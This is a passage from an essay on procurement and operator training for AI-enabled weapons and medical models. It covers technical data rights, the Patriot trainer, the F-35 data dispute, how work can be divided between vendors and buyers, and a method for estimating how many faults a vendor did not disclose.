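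In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that it duplicated work elsewhere in the department and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. Operational tests continue because the armed services still have their own testers. But those testers work for the service that wants the weapon, and the smaller central office has to examine fewer programmes or examine each less closely. The effect on training will be hard to trace because test reports won't record weaknesses that nobody looked for.

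### Rights to the facts

A buyer that wants to write its own course needs the vendor's technical information and permission to use it. Under American defence law, the government normally gets unlimited rights to technical data that it needs for operating a system or training people on it, even if the vendor paid for the development. Detailed manufacturing information is an exception.

However, the right to use a document does not guarantee that the government will receive it, because the contract must also order its delivery. Software falls under separate rules, and for a commercial product the government often gets only the standard licence. An army might therefore be free to copy the whole manual but have no access to the failure logs, test results or data behind an AI model.

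The Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer of the F-35 fighter, broad responsibility for supporting the aircraft and did not secure all the technical data it later wanted. A 2023 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that a lack of technical data and training was hampering repairs by military mechanics. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said that year that this kind of arrangement created "a perpetual monopoly". The audit covered mechanics rather than pilots, but an instructor who can't get the vendor's records has the same difficulty.

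A buyer can meet most of a vendor's worries about secrecy by asking only for what the course writer needs. The writer has to know, for example, that a radar misclassifies descending jets and under what conditions, but does not need the source code. The best time to ask is before choosing a supplier, while several companies still want the contract.

### Cost, expertise and updates

A good course takes a long time to write. The project behind the Patriot trainer ran for 20 months and produced lessons that took soldiers a little over two hours. A system updated quarterly could change six times in that period.

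Some parts of a course go out of date faster than others. The Patriot trainer left out the switches and menus and taught people to weigh conflicting information, which they will still have to do after an update. A buyer could keep such lessons for years and add a short supplement for each release, with the new error rates and a practice exercise for each important change. If a release changes how the system classifies targets, the buyer should repeat the silent test before operators rely on the new version.

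Expertise is harder to find. Graves and colleagues found that soldiers who trained Patriot batteries did so on top of their normal jobs, often with little preparation. The Army has a ten-week Master Gunner course for people who train and certify crews, but it is difficult, according to the U.S. Army's *69th ADA prepares Soldiers for Patriot Master Gunner Class*. Retired operators can supply some of this expertise, as they did on the certification team, provided they do not also work for the vendor. A small hospital may have nobody who can evaluate a prediction model.

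Buyers can share this work. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues each ran the same analysis on their own records and compared the results without exchanging patient data. Allied armies could do the same with classified radar logs if they were willing to share their systems' error rates, and only those, with one another.

Buyers can also want to play down problems, as Army officials did when they pushed to release new Patriot software. Moving a course from the vendor to the buyer's programme office could therefore replace one author who has a stake in the system with another. A buyer can reduce this risk by putting people who did not choose the system in charge of the measurements and the exam, and by sending the results to someone outside the programme.

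### Full independence or a division of work

If a fully independent group found the system's faults, wrote the lessons and set the exam without the vendor's help, nobody with a product to sell could soften the course. But the group would know only about the faults it had found. A test with 3,000 tracks has about a 74% chance of missing an error that occurs once in 10,000 tracks, and the vendor might already have seen that error in another customer's records.

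The alternative is for the vendor to supply facts while others decide how to teach and test them. Mass General Brigham divided its measurement work in roughly this way. Epic chose the model's design and inputs, and the hospital group trained it on local records and judged the results. For a weapon, the division might look like this:

| Part of the course | The vendor's job | The job of the buyer or an independent body |
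|---|---|---|
| Known failures | List them with their causes, and update the list with each release | Compare the list with its own records |
| Error rates | Hand over its test data | Measure the rates in local conditions |
| Scenarios | Point out anything technically impossible | Choose the failures and write the exercises |
| Examination | None | Write it, keep it secret from the vendor, and mark it |

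This looks like the better arrangement for most buyers, because it uses the vendor's knowledge but keeps the vendor out of the decisions where its interests matter most. It also costs less than rediscovering every known fault. Full independence makes more sense if the vendor has already concealed something, or if the system is simple enough to test thoroughly.

Its main weakness is that the list of failures may be incomplete. A vendor can leave out a fault deliberately, or because its engineers never told the people who compiled the list, as happened at Boeing. The contract can require the vendor to disclose faults promptly and let instructors question the engineers directly, but the buyer still needs a way to tell whether the list is complete.

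A buyer can estimate how many faults the vendor's list is missing by having its own testers look for faults independently, then checking how many of those they find are on the list. Suppose, for illustration, that the vendor lists 40 faults and the testers find 20, ten of which are on the list. The vendor has listed half of what the testers found, so it may have listed about half of all the faults, which would put the total near 80. The real total is probably higher, because both sides tend to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones. The buyer can add the ten unlisted faults to the exam, and has good reason to ask the vendor about the other missing faults before anyone relies on the system.
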